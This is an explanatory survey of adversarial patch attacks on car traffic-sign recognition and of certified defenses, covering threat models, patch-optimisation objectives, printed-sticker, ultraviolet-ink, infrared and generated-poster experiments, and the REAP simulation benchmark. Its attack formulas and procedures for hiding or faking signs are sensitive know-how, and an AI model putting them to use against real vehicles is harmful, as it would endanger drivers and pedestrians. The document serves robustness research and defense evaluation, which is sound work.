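# Adversarial patch attacks on traffic signs, and how far certified defenses resist them

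## How cars read traffic signs, and what a patch attack and a guarantee are

An adversarial patch is a printed sticker with a pattern computed to make a computer-vision model misread or miss the object it is stuck to. A person can still recognize a stop sign with a patch on it, but a car may read it as a speed limit sign or fail to detect it. Traffic signs are the most studied target because many cars now read them by camera. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, checked the websites and manuals of the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States and found evidence of camera-based sign recognition at thirteen.

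Defenses against such stickers are either empirical or certified. An empirical defense has held up against the attacks that researchers tried on it. A certified defense comes with a mathematical proof that no attack of a stated kind can succeed on a given image. Having a proof is clearly better, but it applies to digital images and a precisely described sticker, while a moving car films real signs from changing distances and sometimes in the rain. Whether the proofs cover stickers on real signs is therefore a separate question.

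### Finding a sign and reading it

A car's traffic-sign recognition system uses a camera to find road signs and read their type. Many systems use a separate model for each task. A detector draws a box around everything in the camera frame that it identifies as a sign. A classifier then uses the contents of each box to pick one type, such as stop, yield or 50 km/h, from a fixed list.

A recent example is the system in *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026), built for a small in-car computer. Its detector looks for signs of any type. The system slightly enlarges the box around each sign, so that the crop includes some background and a slightly misplaced box does less harm. A classifier then sorts the crop into one of 41 types. In *Edge Deployable Lightweight Framework for Real-Time Driver Safety System* (2026), the detector also sorts signs into four broad groups (prohibitory,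 mandatory, danger, other), and a small classifier then chooses among 35 types.

Other systems detect and classify signs at once. According to *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), these single-stage models need less computation, while two-stage ones are more accurate. The terms can be confusing because detectors are also described as one-stage or two-stage. Faster R-CNN, a detector common in this literature, is two-stage because it first proposes boxes and then labels them, all inside one model. The difference between detection and classification matters for the defenses because most of the proofs concern classifiers, and a classifier gets no input if the detector misses the sign.

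The standard test for reading signs is the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). Stallkamp and colleagues (2011) assembled more than 50,000 photographs of signs in 43 classes, some far more common than others. According to INI, the institute in Bochum that hosts the data, each image is cropped to one sign with a border of about 10% around it, and the images range from 15×15 to 250×250 pixels. INI's leaderboard lists human performance at 98.84% and the best network at 99.71%, which leaves little to improve on clean crops. Houben and colleagues (2013) cautioned that classifiers match people only "given previous optimal detection", and GTSRB does not test detection because its signs are already cropped.

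Detectors need a different score because they can fail in more ways. They can miss a sign, mistake a mailbox for one, or put the box in the wrong place. The usual score is mean average precision (mAP), and KAUST Academy's *Understanding mAP* explains how to compute it. Intersection over union is the area that a predicted box shares with the true one, divided by the area the two cover together. A box with the right label commonly counts as correct if this ratio is at least 0.5. Going down the list of predictions from most to least confident gives a running precision (the share of predictions so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found so far). The area under the curve of precision against recall is the average precision for one class, and mAP is the mean over all classes. A stricter variant averages the result over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

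### What the attacker may do

A claim that a system is "robust to patches" means little unless it specifies which patches. The threat model specifies the size, shape, number and position of the patches the attacker may use, and how much the attacker knows about the system. The notation in *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) works well for all of the defenses.

Let x be the clean image. Let r be a grid of the same width and height, with 0 at every pixel under the patch and 1 everywhere else. R is the set of regions open to the attacker, for instance every possible position of a 42×42-pixel square. The attacker picks one r from R, and any image z whatsoever, and produces

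x′ = r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ z

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Outside the patch r equals 1, so the original image survives untouched. Inside it r equals 0, and the attacker's pixels replace the original completely. The set of all images that an attacker can make in this way from x is A(x).

Most of the research assumes that the attacker knows everything about the defense and can place one square patch anywhere in the image. The defender knows only an upper estimate of the patch's size. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) observe in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* that the attacker may leave some pixels of the square unchanged, so a proof for squares also covers any other shape that fits inside one.

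Patch attacks differ from those in the older and larger branch of research on adversarial examples, which studies faint changes spread over the whole image. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, give the usual definition, in which the attacker may choose any image within a small distance ε of the original, ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. Under the most common way to measure that distance, every pixel may change, but none by more than ε. A patch attacker changes only a few pixels, but may change each one by any amount. Someone who puts a sticker on a sign cannot change the background behind it, and Chiang and colleagues consider whole-image changes unrealistic for attacks on physical objects.

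Attacks on signs differ in the error they are meant to cause. In a misreading attack, the system detects the sign but assigns it the wrong type, either a particular one the attacker chose or any wrong one. A hiding attack makes the system miss a real sign. An appearing attack makes the system report a sign that is not there, and it requires no access to a real sign. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists billboards, the backs of vehicles and pedestrians' clothing as possible carriers. Its example of the danger is a phantom 5 km/h limit on a highway, which could make a car brake hard in fast traffic.

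Attacks also differ in what the attacker prints. Some use stickers that cover part of a sign's face, and others use a poster that replaces the entire face or stands alone as a fake. Wang and colleagues treat stickers as the practical tool for hiding attacks and posters as the one for appearing attacks. In the notation above, a poster is a region r as large as the sign. This is difficult for any defense that works by ignoring the patch, because none of the sign remains.

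Finally, attacks differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target model and can compute exactly how each pixel affects its output. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the patch on another model and hopes that it also works on the target. Transfer is the realistic case for production cars, because their software is closed. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense and aimed at the defended system. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes adaptive attacks as white-box in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and justifies assuming that the attacker knows this much as a way of testing against the worst case.

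### Why surviving known attacks was not enough

Two early patch defenses show what goes wrong when defenses are tested without adaptive attacks. Local Gradient Smoothing dimmed any area where pixel values changed sharply, as they do inside adversarial patches. Digital Watermarking blanked out dense clusters of pixels that had an unusually strong influence on the classifier's error. Both had good published results.

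Chiang and colleagues mostly reproduced those results with a standard attack on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Against patches of 42×42 pixels, about 2% of the image, accuracy was 78% with Local Gradient Smoothing and 56% with Digital Watermarking. Then they adapted the attack to each defense. For Local Gradient Smoothing, they included the smoothing step when computing how to change the patch. For Digital Watermarking, they ran the blanking step as usual but treated it as having no effect when computing the changes. Accuracy fell to 14% and 13%, respectively, and to 3% and 5% with patches of 60×60 pixels. The attack was still weak, because it could place patches only in the corners of the image.

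This pattern extends well beyond patches. NIST describes a history of defenses that did well against weak attacks until somebody tried a stronger one, and cites one research group that got around 13 published defenses with adaptive attacks. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared eleven patch defenses on pictures of people rather than signs, and concluded that adaptive attacks can still get past many of them.

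A defender wants to know the accuracy under the worst patch in the worst place, but experimenters can only search for that patch, partly because there are too many to try. Even in a tiny color image of 32×32 pixels, a 5×5 patch has 28 × 28 = 784 possible positions and, with 256 levels for each of its 75 color values, more than 10^180 possible patterns. A search that misses the worst patch makes the defense look better than it is, so any accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound on the accuracy under the worst patch.

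Chiang and colleagues responded with the first certified defense against patches. They fix a position and let every pixel under the patch take any value from 0 to 1, while every other pixel keeps its actual value. Then they calculate, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values that each part of the network could reach. If these bounds show that the correct class must still outscore all others, no pattern in that position can change the answer. They repeat this calculation for every position, which replaces a search through 10^180 patterns and covers all of them. However, the method takes a lot of computation to train, does not scale to large images and considerably lowers accuracy on unpatched images.

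### Certificates, and what they count

Call the defended model D, and let y be the correct label of image x. A certificate is a proof that

D(x′) = y for every x′ in A(x).

Unlike a test, a certificate covers every attack within the threat model, including those that nobody has invented yet. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that have a certificate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test set has 1,000 pictures of signs. The defended classifier reads 960 correctly when there is no patch, so its clean accuracy is 96%. It has certificates for 700, so its certified accuracy is 70%. Researchers then run the strongest attack they know, and the classifier reads 850 correctly. Its true worst-case accuracy on this test set is therefore between 70% and 85%. A stronger attack may lower the upper figure, but not below 70%. The attack fooled the classifier on 110 of the 960 signs it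 reads correctly without a patch. The classifier read another 150 correctly under attack but has no certificate for them, so a different patch might still fool it. The 70% guarantee doesn't apply if the attacker uses a patch larger than the threat model allows.

The check needs the correct label, which a car on the road doesn't have. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal state that they do not aim to guarantee correctness for individual images in the wild. Their certified accuracy estimates how robust the system will be once it is in use.

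The definition above describes certified recovery, where the system returns the correct label despite the patch. Certified detection is a weaker guarantee that, for every x′ in A(x), the system either returns the correct label or raises an alarm. An attacker can then no longer cause a wrong label without an alarm, but may be able to keep triggering the alarm at will. That may be tolerable in a car with an attentive driver, but in a car with no driver, an alarm without a label may itself be a failure.

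Of the best-known defenses, PatchCleanser and derandomized smoothing are certified defenses for classifiers, while Segment-and-Complete is an empirical defense for detectors. PatchCleanser aims at recovery. It covers parts of the image with masks, one and then two at a time, to find the label that does not depend on the patch. Derandomized smoothing classifies many small pieces of the image separately and takes a vote, and a patch can corrupt only a known number of the votes. Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) introduced Segment-and-Complete in *Segment and Complete*. One network marks the pixels that seem to belong to a patch, a second step extends the marks to full patch shapes, and the system removes the result from the image. The paper proves that the removed area contains the whole patch if the network's marks differ from the true patch in few enough pixels. It does not prove that the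 marks will be that accurate under attack, and removing the patch does not guarantee that the detector gets the rest of the image right.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof of robustness applies to one model, one labelled image and one threat model. In their 2023 survey *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues point out that most certified defenses cover only classification and a single small patch, and that none covers a complete driving system.

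Benchmarks make systems comparable, but their images are cleaner than real driving footage. When Mishra and colleagues tested three existing sign-recognition models on the driving videos behind the same benchmark instead of its still images, the models' mAP at the 0.5 threshold fell by 20 to 30 percentage points. Blur, glare and signs visible only briefly caused the drop, even though no one was attacking the models.

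Simulation lets researchers test the same patch on thousands of images of signs at different angles, distances and light levels, far more than anyone could test with printed patches on real signs. The results are only as accurate as the simulation of paper, ink and cameras.

Only a field test covers the whole product, including parts that researchers did not know about. Wang and colleagues found that production cars commonly keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. A hiding attack on such a car must therefore succeed at every moment when the system could detect the sign, while an appearing attack needs to succeed only once. Testing the model alone would not reveal this difference. But field tests are small (this one covered four vehicle models, with stop signs and 25 mph signs), and they rely on transfer attacks because the software is closed. A sticker's failure on a production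 car is evidence that this sticker is ineffective, but much weaker evidence that the car would resist a sticker computed with access to its software.

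## Laboratory and field experiments: how patches are computed and tested on research models

Researchers compute an adversarial patch much as they train a neural network. In training, a loss function measures how far the network's answer is from the right one, and an algorithm changes the network's weights in small steps to lower that loss. An attacker with full access to a model keeps the weights fixed and changes the patch's pixels instead. The attacker calculates how the loss depends on each pixel, adjusts every pixel's value slightly in the direction that makes an error more likely, and repeats this many times.

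Fooling a classifier on one digital image is easy. A sticker on a road sign also has to work from changing distances and angles, against backgrounds the attacker does not control, and after a printer and a camera have distorted its colors. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) combined these requirements in a single formula, Robust Physical Perturbations, and tested the resulting stickers on a real stop sign.

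### From one image to a printed sticker

Let x be a photograph of a stop sign, f_θ the classifier with its fixed weights θ, and y* the wrong type that the attacker has chosen, such as a 45 mph speed limit. For this one photograph, the attacker looks for the change δ to the pixels that minimizes

λ‖δ‖ₚ + J(f_θ(x + δ), y*)

J is the loss, which is low when the classifier's output is close to y*. ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the change, and λ sets how heavily that size counts. An attacker who would accept any wrong type raises the loss for the correct type instead.

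Eykholt and colleagues confine the change to the sign's surface with a mask M_x, a grid that is 1 where the sticker goes and 0 elsewhere. (The grid r in the threat-model notation is instead 0 under the patch.) To choose the spot, they first let the mask cover the whole sign and use a size penalty that favors changing only a few pixels. The remaining changes cluster where the classifier is most sensitive. They put a smaller mask there, shaped like graffiti so that people would ignore it, and compute the change again.

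To deal with changing views, they use a version of expectation over transformation, which Athalye and colleagues developed at about the same time. The attacker lowers the average loss over many versions of the image instead of the loss for one. At each step, the algorithm draws a few random versions, calculates the loss for each and adjusts the pixel values in the direction that lowers the average. For example, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, draw four versions per step, each rotated by up to 15 degrees and slightly changed in size, brightness and contrast. Eykholt and colleagues also include real photographs of the sign from different distances and angles, because they suspect that artificial changes miss some physical effects.

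The last requirement is that a printer can reproduce the colors. Eykholt and colleagues take their penalty from Sharif and colleagues, who had used it to print eyeglass frames that fooled face recognition:

NPS = Σ_{p̂ ∈ R(δ)} Π_{p′ ∈ P} |p̂ − p′|

R(δ) is the set of colors in the sticker, and P is the set of colors the printer can produce. For each sticker color p̂, the formula multiplies its distances from all the printable colors. If p̂ matches one of them exactly, one distance is zero and so is the product. Colors far from every printable color add a lot to the sum.

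Together, these parts give the published objective. The attacker minimizes over δ

λ‖M_x · δ‖ₚ + NPS + E_{x_i ∼ X^V} J(f_θ(x_i + T_i(M_x · δ)), y*)

X^V is the collection of possible images of the sign under varying conditions, x_i is one image drawn from it, and E is the average over such draws. T_i gives the sticker the same rotation, scaling and other transformations as the sign has in x_i, so the sticker stays in place on the sign. The first term keeps the change small, the second keeps it printable, and the third makes the classifier output y* from as many viewpoints as possible.

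These requirements all make the attacker's job harder. Certified defenses assume an attacker who faces none of them and only has to fool the model on one fixed image. In that respect, they assume a stronger attacker than one who has to use a printed patch. Whether a certificate covers a real sticker depends mostly on the sticker's size, shape and number of pieces.

### Hiding a sign from a detector

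An attacker targeting a classifier has to change only one answer per image. A detector proposes many overlapping boxes, each with its own scores, and it misses the sign only if no box around the sign scores above the confidence threshold. Eykholt and colleagues left detectors out of this work and cited experiments by Lu and colleagues in which altered road signs had failed to fool detectors. Eykholt's group later extended its method to YOLO, a widely used family of one-stage detectors.

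The change to the objective is mostly a change of loss. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ITPATCH*, give one version for each kind of attack. To hide a sign, the attacker minimizes

Pr(object) · Pr(class) + β · IoU

Pr(object) is the detector's confidence that a box contains any object, and Pr(class) is its confidence in the object's type. IoU is the intersection over union of the predicted box and the true one, and β is a weight. Lowering the confidence and pushing the box off the sign therefore both help the attacker. For an appearing attack, the attacker minimizes −Pr(object) · Pr(class), which raises the confidence, and drops the overlap term because there is no real sign for the box to overlap.

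Ma and colleagues use a more economical loss for their appearing attack. They take the k boxes that overlap most with the fake sign and average

max(0, T − c)²

where c is a box's confidence in the target type and T is the detector's threshold. The loss is zero once a box passes the threshold, since extra confidence would gain the attacker nothing.

### The experiments of 2017

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, did not work with traffic signs. They wanted one sticker that would make a classifier report a toaster in any scene. Their operator A(p, x, l, t) transforms the patch p by t (a rotation or a change of scale) and pastes it into image x at location l, and they looked for the patch that maximizes

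E_{x ∼ X, t ∼ T, l ∼ L} [log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))]

with ŷ the target class. This is expectation over transformation with two more things to average over, the image and the location. Averaging over images is what makes the patch universal, because it can't rely on any particular background.

"Adversarial Patch" describes a patch computed against five ImageNet classifiers together. For a transfer test, another patch was computed on four of the classifiers and tried on the fifth. Patches of each size were pasted at random places into 400 random images. An ordinary photograph of a toaster, pasted in as a control, did much worse than the computed patches, so the effect did not come simply from showing the classifier a toaster. In the physical demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed sticker next to the banana, it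 labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. Transfer to a commercial phone app was weak, and worked only when the patch took up a significant part of the picture.

Brown and colleagues suspect that the patch works because a classifier must give each image a single label, so it picks the most conspicuous item, and the patch is more conspicuous to it than any real object. They expected a detector to label the patch as a toaster without changing its labels for other objects. If they are right, the stage of a two-stage sign system that classifies signs is more vulnerable to this kind of patch than the stage that locates them, because it must also give each crop a single label.

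Eykholt and colleagues tested attacks on real signs, using two classifiers of their own. LISA-CNN sorted 17 types of American sign with 91% accuracy. GTSRB-CNN used the German benchmark, with American stop signs swapped in for the German ones, and reached 95.7% accuracy. In the stationary tests, they photographed each sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 meters) and up to 60 degrees off center. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier labeled the altered sign as the chosen wrong type and labeled an unaltered sign correctly from the same position. This excluded errors the classifier would have made anyway.

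For the drive-by tests, the researchers mounted a smartphone in a car, started filming about 250 feet (76 meters) from the sign and drove toward it on a straight track at up to 20 mph. They classified every tenth frame because they assumed a real car would not have time to process them all.

| Altered sign | Classifier | Stationary success | Drive-by success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign poster with faint changes | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
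| Right-turn poster with faint changes to the arrow | LISA-CNN | 73.3% | not reported |
| Stop sign with graffiti-like stickers | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | not reported |
| Stop sign with black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stop sign with black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

The stationary figures are rough because each of the 15 positions accounts for almost 7 percentage points. Some successes were also narrow. From 5 feet and 15 degrees, LISA-CNN gave the sign with black and white stickers a 39% chance of being a 45 mph limit and a 30% chance of being a stop sign. The graffiti-like stickers failed in five positions, all within 10 feet of the sign.

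A bigger problem is that the researchers cropped the sign out of every image by hand, to match the images they had used to compute the stickers. In a car, a detector crops the sign less precisely. When the researchers used partly random crops instead, the attacker had much less control over which sign the classifier reported, but the classifier still misclassified signs almost as often. The black and white stickers caused the chosen error in 70% of cases on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, and an error of any kind in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively.

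### Ink, infrared light and generated pictures

People can see an ordinary sticker, and it affects every car that passes. In much of the recent work, researchers have tried to avoid one or both of these drawbacks for an attacker.

*The Fluorescent Veil* (Yuan, Han and colleagues, 2025), the version of the *ITPATCH* work published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, describes an attack with ink that is nearly transparent until an ultraviolet lamp makes it glow. The attacker can therefore switch the attack on for one particular car. A search algorithm varies the position, size, color and opacity of a few circles, using only the model's outputs and no gradients.

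For the road test, the researchers filmed signs with the cameras of a Tesla Model Y on a closed road. The Tesla supplied only the video, and the researchers ran their own recognition models on a separate computer. In dim light (200 lux), the appearing attack succeeded in more than 98% of frames on both detectors, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, and the misreading attack succeeded in 99 to 100% of frames on four classifiers. Hiding a real sign worked in 92% of frames on YOLOv3 and 88% on Faster R-CNN. The glow stood out less in brighter light. At 3,000 lux, the appearing attack still succeeded in 83 to 90% of frames and the misreading attack in 75 to 84%, but hiding fell to 31% on YOLOv3 and 26% on Faster R-CNN.

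Yuan and colleagues tested the appearing attack at up to 3,000 lux, which is too dim to support their claim that it works even in clear daylight. Ma and colleagues measured about 7,000 lux on a cloudy day and 18,000 in sunshine. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, the attack's success rate against Faster R-CNN fell from 91% when the vehicle was stationary to 77% at 15 km/h, the highest speed they tried.

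The claim that the ink "bypasses" five popular defenses also needs qualifying, because none of them is specific to patches and the comparison includes no certified patch defense. Attack success stayed at 96.7% or higher against all five, which include image smoothing, random changes to the input and adversarial training (training the model on attacked images).

In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) put a small rotating display in front of the sign. Its lights draw a pattern in the near infrared, which people cannot see but many camera sensors can detect. To choose the display's position without gradients, the researchers pasted images of it onto a picture of the sign at every point of a grid, counted the errors at each point and mounted the real display where the count was highest. They then filmed a stop sign and a German 30 km/h sign from 5, 10, 15 and 20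 meters, and ran each frame of a 30-second clip through a classifier.

On the stop sign, a 30 cm display fooled one classifier (ResNet-50) in at least 99.7% of frames at every distance. On the 30 km/h sign, its success rate was 2 to 17% at 5 meters and 77 to 99.5% at 10 meters, depending on the classifier and the pattern. A 10 cm display had a success rate of 0 to 4% at 5 meters and 98 to 100% at 10 meters. A car approaching such a sign might read it correctly only when it has a few meters left to react. With the 30 cm display spinning and its lights off, both classifiers read every frame correctly, so the light caused the errors, not the obstruction.

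The attack works only if the camera has no infrared filter and its exposure lasts long enough to capture a full turn of the display, which excludes bright daylight. Yuan and colleagues consider infrared attacks easy to counter, citing reports that most commercial cameras have such a filter. Kühr and colleagues say that some driver-assistance systems already use infrared-sensitive cameras to see at night. Both can be true, in which case a car's vulnerability depends on whether its camera has the filter, which its owner is unlikely to know. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, instead project a pattern onto the sign and can choose which wrong sign type the classifier reports. They also built a detector for such projections, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of up to 99%.

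Ji and colleagues also use printed patterns, but place them along the sign's edge, where they leave the number or symbol readable. Each patch is a thin ring in colors and textures close to the sign's own, and covers on average less than 10% of the image. On digital images, the patches fooled four classifiers at rates of 80 to 92%. For the physical test, the researchers printed whole pictures of altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 meters, straight on and from 15 degrees to either side. The model used to compute the rings misclassified 78.3% of the photographs, and three other models misclassified 43 to 52%. These conditions favored the attack, because the researchers printed the examples that had transferred best in the digital tests and kept the angles within the range they had averaged over when computing the rings. Even so, the success rate fell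 as the distance increased from 0.5 to 1.5 meters.

The ring's shape is more interesting than its success rate, because a ring around the whole sign fits only inside a square as large as the sign. However few pixels the ring has, a defense certified against square patches covering 2% of the image does not guarantee protection against it.

The fluorescent ink raises a different difficulty. A certificate applies regardless of how the patch's colors are produced, but only if every pixel outside the patch keeps its original value. The ultraviolet lamp shines on the whole sign, and Yuan and colleagues' simulation brightens all of it, the inked area more than the rest. Strictly speaking, the resulting image is outside the patch threat model even if the inked circle is small.

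Ma and colleagues' appearing attack replaces the sticker with a whole picture. They use a text-to-image model and steer it toward pictures that a detector classifies as a stop sign or a 5 km/h limit sign. One part of the loss raises the detector's confidence. The other keeps the picture close to a description that leaves out the sign's usual identifying features, for example a sign with a ghost painted on it instead of the word "STOP". Removing the first part cut the success rate for stop signs in digital tests from about 82% to 1%. Success stayed high without the second part, but the word "STOP" often reappeared in the picture.

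They printed the results as 60 cm posters and filmed them from 0 to 30 meters at several angles, in sunshine, under cloud and at night. The detector reported the intended sign in 83.3% of frames overall. That rate was at least 96.6% in every light for the fake speed limit, but for the fake stop sign it fell from 85.4% in sunshine to 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night.

This method stands out for how well its pictures transfer to other models. Ma and colleagues computed them on YOLOv5, but the fake stop sign also fooled six other detectors when seen straight on in sunshine, in 64% (YOLOv4) to 100% (Faster R-CNN) of frames. In their digital comparison, an older attack that adjusts individual pixels transferred far less well, with a success rate of 98.6% on the model used to compute it and between 0.5% and 20.4% on seven others. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear why generated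 pictures transfer so well.

Of 121 people, 21% took the pictures for real signs, compared with 90% for actual signs. The attacker needs the first figure to be low. But the pictures stood out more than one might expect, as only 41% of people thought that such a picture was likely to appear in daily life. That was still much higher than the 12 to 14% for two pixel-based attacks.

### How much of the effect is just covering the sign?

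A large sticker hides part of the sign, and a model may fail for that reason alone. Most of the experiments above don't control for this. D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) controlled for it in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection* by comparing computed patches with plain white and black squares in the same places.

They used a Quanser QCar, a small research car with a camera and an onboard computer. They trained a YOLOv5 detector on images combining GTSRB signs with backgrounds from the car's camera, and computed the patches on a larger version of the same detector. As in Ma and colleagues' work, an image generator produced the patches, starting from pictures of a peacock, a dog and a bear. The loss had one term for the detector's confidence in "stop" and another that penalized sharp differences between neighboring pixels, which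 helps with printing.

They then put the patches on a stop sign in three sizes and three places, at five distances from 0.30 to 0.90 meters. Car and sign stood still while the detector ran for 15 seconds. The outcome is the change in the detector's average confidence that the sign is a stop sign, so a negative number means that the patch had an effect. These are the results for the largest patches, averaged over the three places:

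| Distance | Confidence without patch | White square | Black square | Three computed patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.78 | −0.27 | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.36 |
| 0.38 m | 0.71 | −0.24 | −0.26 | −0.29 to −0.31 |
| 0.45 m | 0.85 | −0.13 | −0.08 | −0.04 to −0.15 |
| 0.60 m | 0.79 | −0.06 | −0.15 | −0.04 to −0.11 |
| 0.90 m | 0.90 | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.00 to −0.01 |

At the closest distance, the computed patches beat the plain squares, but the squares achieved about 70% of the same effect. The black square did better than all three computed patches at 0.60 meters, and the white square did at 0.90 meters. The clearest evidence for the computed patterns comes from the smallest size at 0.30 meters, where the computed patches lowered confidence by 0.13 to 0.22 and the plain squares did not lower it at all. From 0.38 meters on, the small patches had almost no effect.

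The detector's confidence at a given distance and patch size also varied with where the patch was on the sign. The published table averages over the three positions, so it does not show the effect of the most effective one, which an attacker would use. It is also unclear how often the detector would have missed the sign. The largest average drop leaves a confidence of about 0.42, and whether that counts as a detection depends on the threshold.

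D'Urso and colleagues found a much weaker effect than the other studies did, perhaps partly because of the patches and partly because they report a change in confidence, while the others report a share of errors. Every such experiment should include a plain square for comparison. Eykholt and colleagues' formula for success excludes errors on unaltered signs, but it would still count as successes any errors that a sticker of the same size would have caused regardless of its design.

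### A few signs and the researchers' own models

The success rates in these papers are less precise than they look. Yuan and colleagues classified 4,374 frames at 200 lux, but at 30 frames per second that is less than two and a half minutes of video, and neighboring frames of the same sign are nearly identical. Kühr and colleagues' percentages come from 30-second clips of two signs. D'Urso and colleagues used one sign, and Ma and colleagues' main results concern two types of sign. These results are weak evidence of how an attack would do on a faded sign, a sign behind a branch, or one of the dozens of types that nobody tested.

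The success rate per frame is also the wrong measure of an attack's effect on a car. Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to take a vote over several frames before acting. An attack that succeeds in 85% of frames could then be almost certain to fool the car, and one that succeeds in 40% could fail, depending on when the errors occur. When Ma and colleagues put their fake stop sign into a driving simulator, the simulated car stopped for it in all ten runs. It never stopped for the older attacks. Ma and colleagues attribute this mainly to those attacks' short range; the detector recognized one of them too late for the car to react.

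The researchers also chose the test conditions, mostly ones that gave the attack a fair chance, such as dry weather, a straight road and a speed of at most 20 mph. That is reasonable for showing that an attack is possible, but estimating how often one would succeed on an ordinary road would require a representative sample of signs and conditions. Simulations on photographs of thousands of signs come closer to such a sample.

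Nearly all of these results come from models that the researchers trained or downloaded, and they often computed the patch on the same model they attacked. Ji and colleagues' rings lost about a third or more of their success when other classifiers were given the same photographs. Those classifiers had also been trained on the same data, which someone attacking a production car could not count on. Kühr and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the recognition models and not a complete vehicle.

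## Simulation on thousands of photographed signs

Printing, mounting and filming real stickers takes so long that researchers still test only a few signs. The physical test in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses one 35 mph sign with two printed bars. The researchers photographed it from four distances, all under 5 meters, and ran four standard classifiers on the photographs. The classifiers read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases.

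The usual alternative is to paste a patch into digital images. This works for thousands of images, but the pasted patch often faces the camera squarely and at full brightness, even where the sign is turned away or in shade. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) provides 14,651 real signs in 8,433 street photographs, along with the settings needed to draw a patch on each sign as it would look in that photograph. An older collection, APRICOT, has about 1,000 photographs of physically printed patches, but researchers can't swap in new ones.

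### Drawing a sticker onto a photographed sign

The photographs come from Mapillary Vistas, a worldwide collection of street images that includes the outline of every sign. A program fits an ellipse or a polygon to the outline and picks four key points, such as four corners of a stop sign or the ends of a round sign's long and short axes. Because a sign is flat, the positions of these four points in the image determine where every other point on its face appears, a mapping called the perspective transform. Triangular signs have only three corners, so the program uses a simpler transform for them. The researchers checked every annotation by eye and corrected the errors.

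The second step adjusts the patch to the light:

P_relit = αP + β

P is the patch, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), α is the contrast and β is the brightness. The program sets β to the 20th percentile of the pixel values on the real sign, and α to the 80th percentile minus the 20th. If a shaded sign has a 20th percentile of 0.2 and an 80th of 0.5, then β is 0.2 and α is 0.3, so black parts of the patch become dark gray (0.2) and white parts mid-gray (0.5). The rule uses one contrast and one brightness for the whole sign, so it cannot reproduce a shadow that falls across half of it.

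The finished image is

X′ = t(M) ⊙ t(P_relit) + (1 − t(M)) ⊙ X

where X is the photograph, M is 1 under the patch and 0 elsewhere, and t is the perspective transform. This is the threat model's replacement formula, except that the attacker's pixels first pass through the camera angle and the light. An attacker can calculate gradients through both steps and so compute patches that allow for them.

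Hingun and colleagues state patch sizes in inches, which describe a real sticker better than pixels do. The small patch is 10×10 inches (25×25 cm), the medium one is 10×20 inches, and the large one is two 10×20-inch patches. To convert inches to pixels, they assume that every sign is the standard size for its type on American expressways, which is 36 inches for a stop sign. Real stop signs may also measure 24 or 48 inches, and many of the photographs are from other countries. If a photographed stop sign is 24 inches wide, the "10-inch" patch on it represents a sticker of less than 7 inches.

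To check the rendering, the researchers photographed 11 signs in four scenes, with and without a printed patch, for a total of 44 pairs. They then drew the patch digitally onto each patch-free photograph and compared the result with the matching photograph of the printed patch. The perspective transform put the patch's corners about a third closer to their true positions than simply moving and scaling the patch did. The typical error in pixel values was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly lower than with more elaborate relighting methods, so the drawn patches look about right. The researchers did not publish a comparison of how often the real and drawn patches fooled a detector, which matters more for a test of attacks.

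### Results by patch size and type of sign

The benchmark has two versions. REAP sorts the signs into their 100 most common types, and REAP-S sorts them into 11 groups by shape and size. REAP-S puts all circular signs in one group, so a patch that turned a 30 km/h limit into an 80 km/h limit would count as a failed attack.

The researchers attacked three detectors: Faster R-CNN, the one-stage YOLOF, and DINO, which is built on a transformer. The attacker has full access to the detector but computes only one patch for each type of sign, from 5 photographs (50 in REAP-S), and then uses it on all the other signs of that type. Hingun and colleagues consider this the more alarming threat, because one design would work on a great many signs. These are the percentages of signs that the detectors missed or misread in REAP, averaged over the 100 types:

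| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 18.5 | 14.1 |
| Small | 15.4 | 33.7 | 32.0 |
| Medium | 22.4 | 42.7 | 35.4 |
| Large | 50.0 | 72.8 | 62.8 |

The small patch therefore added 11 to 18 percentage points of errors, and the large one 46 to 54.

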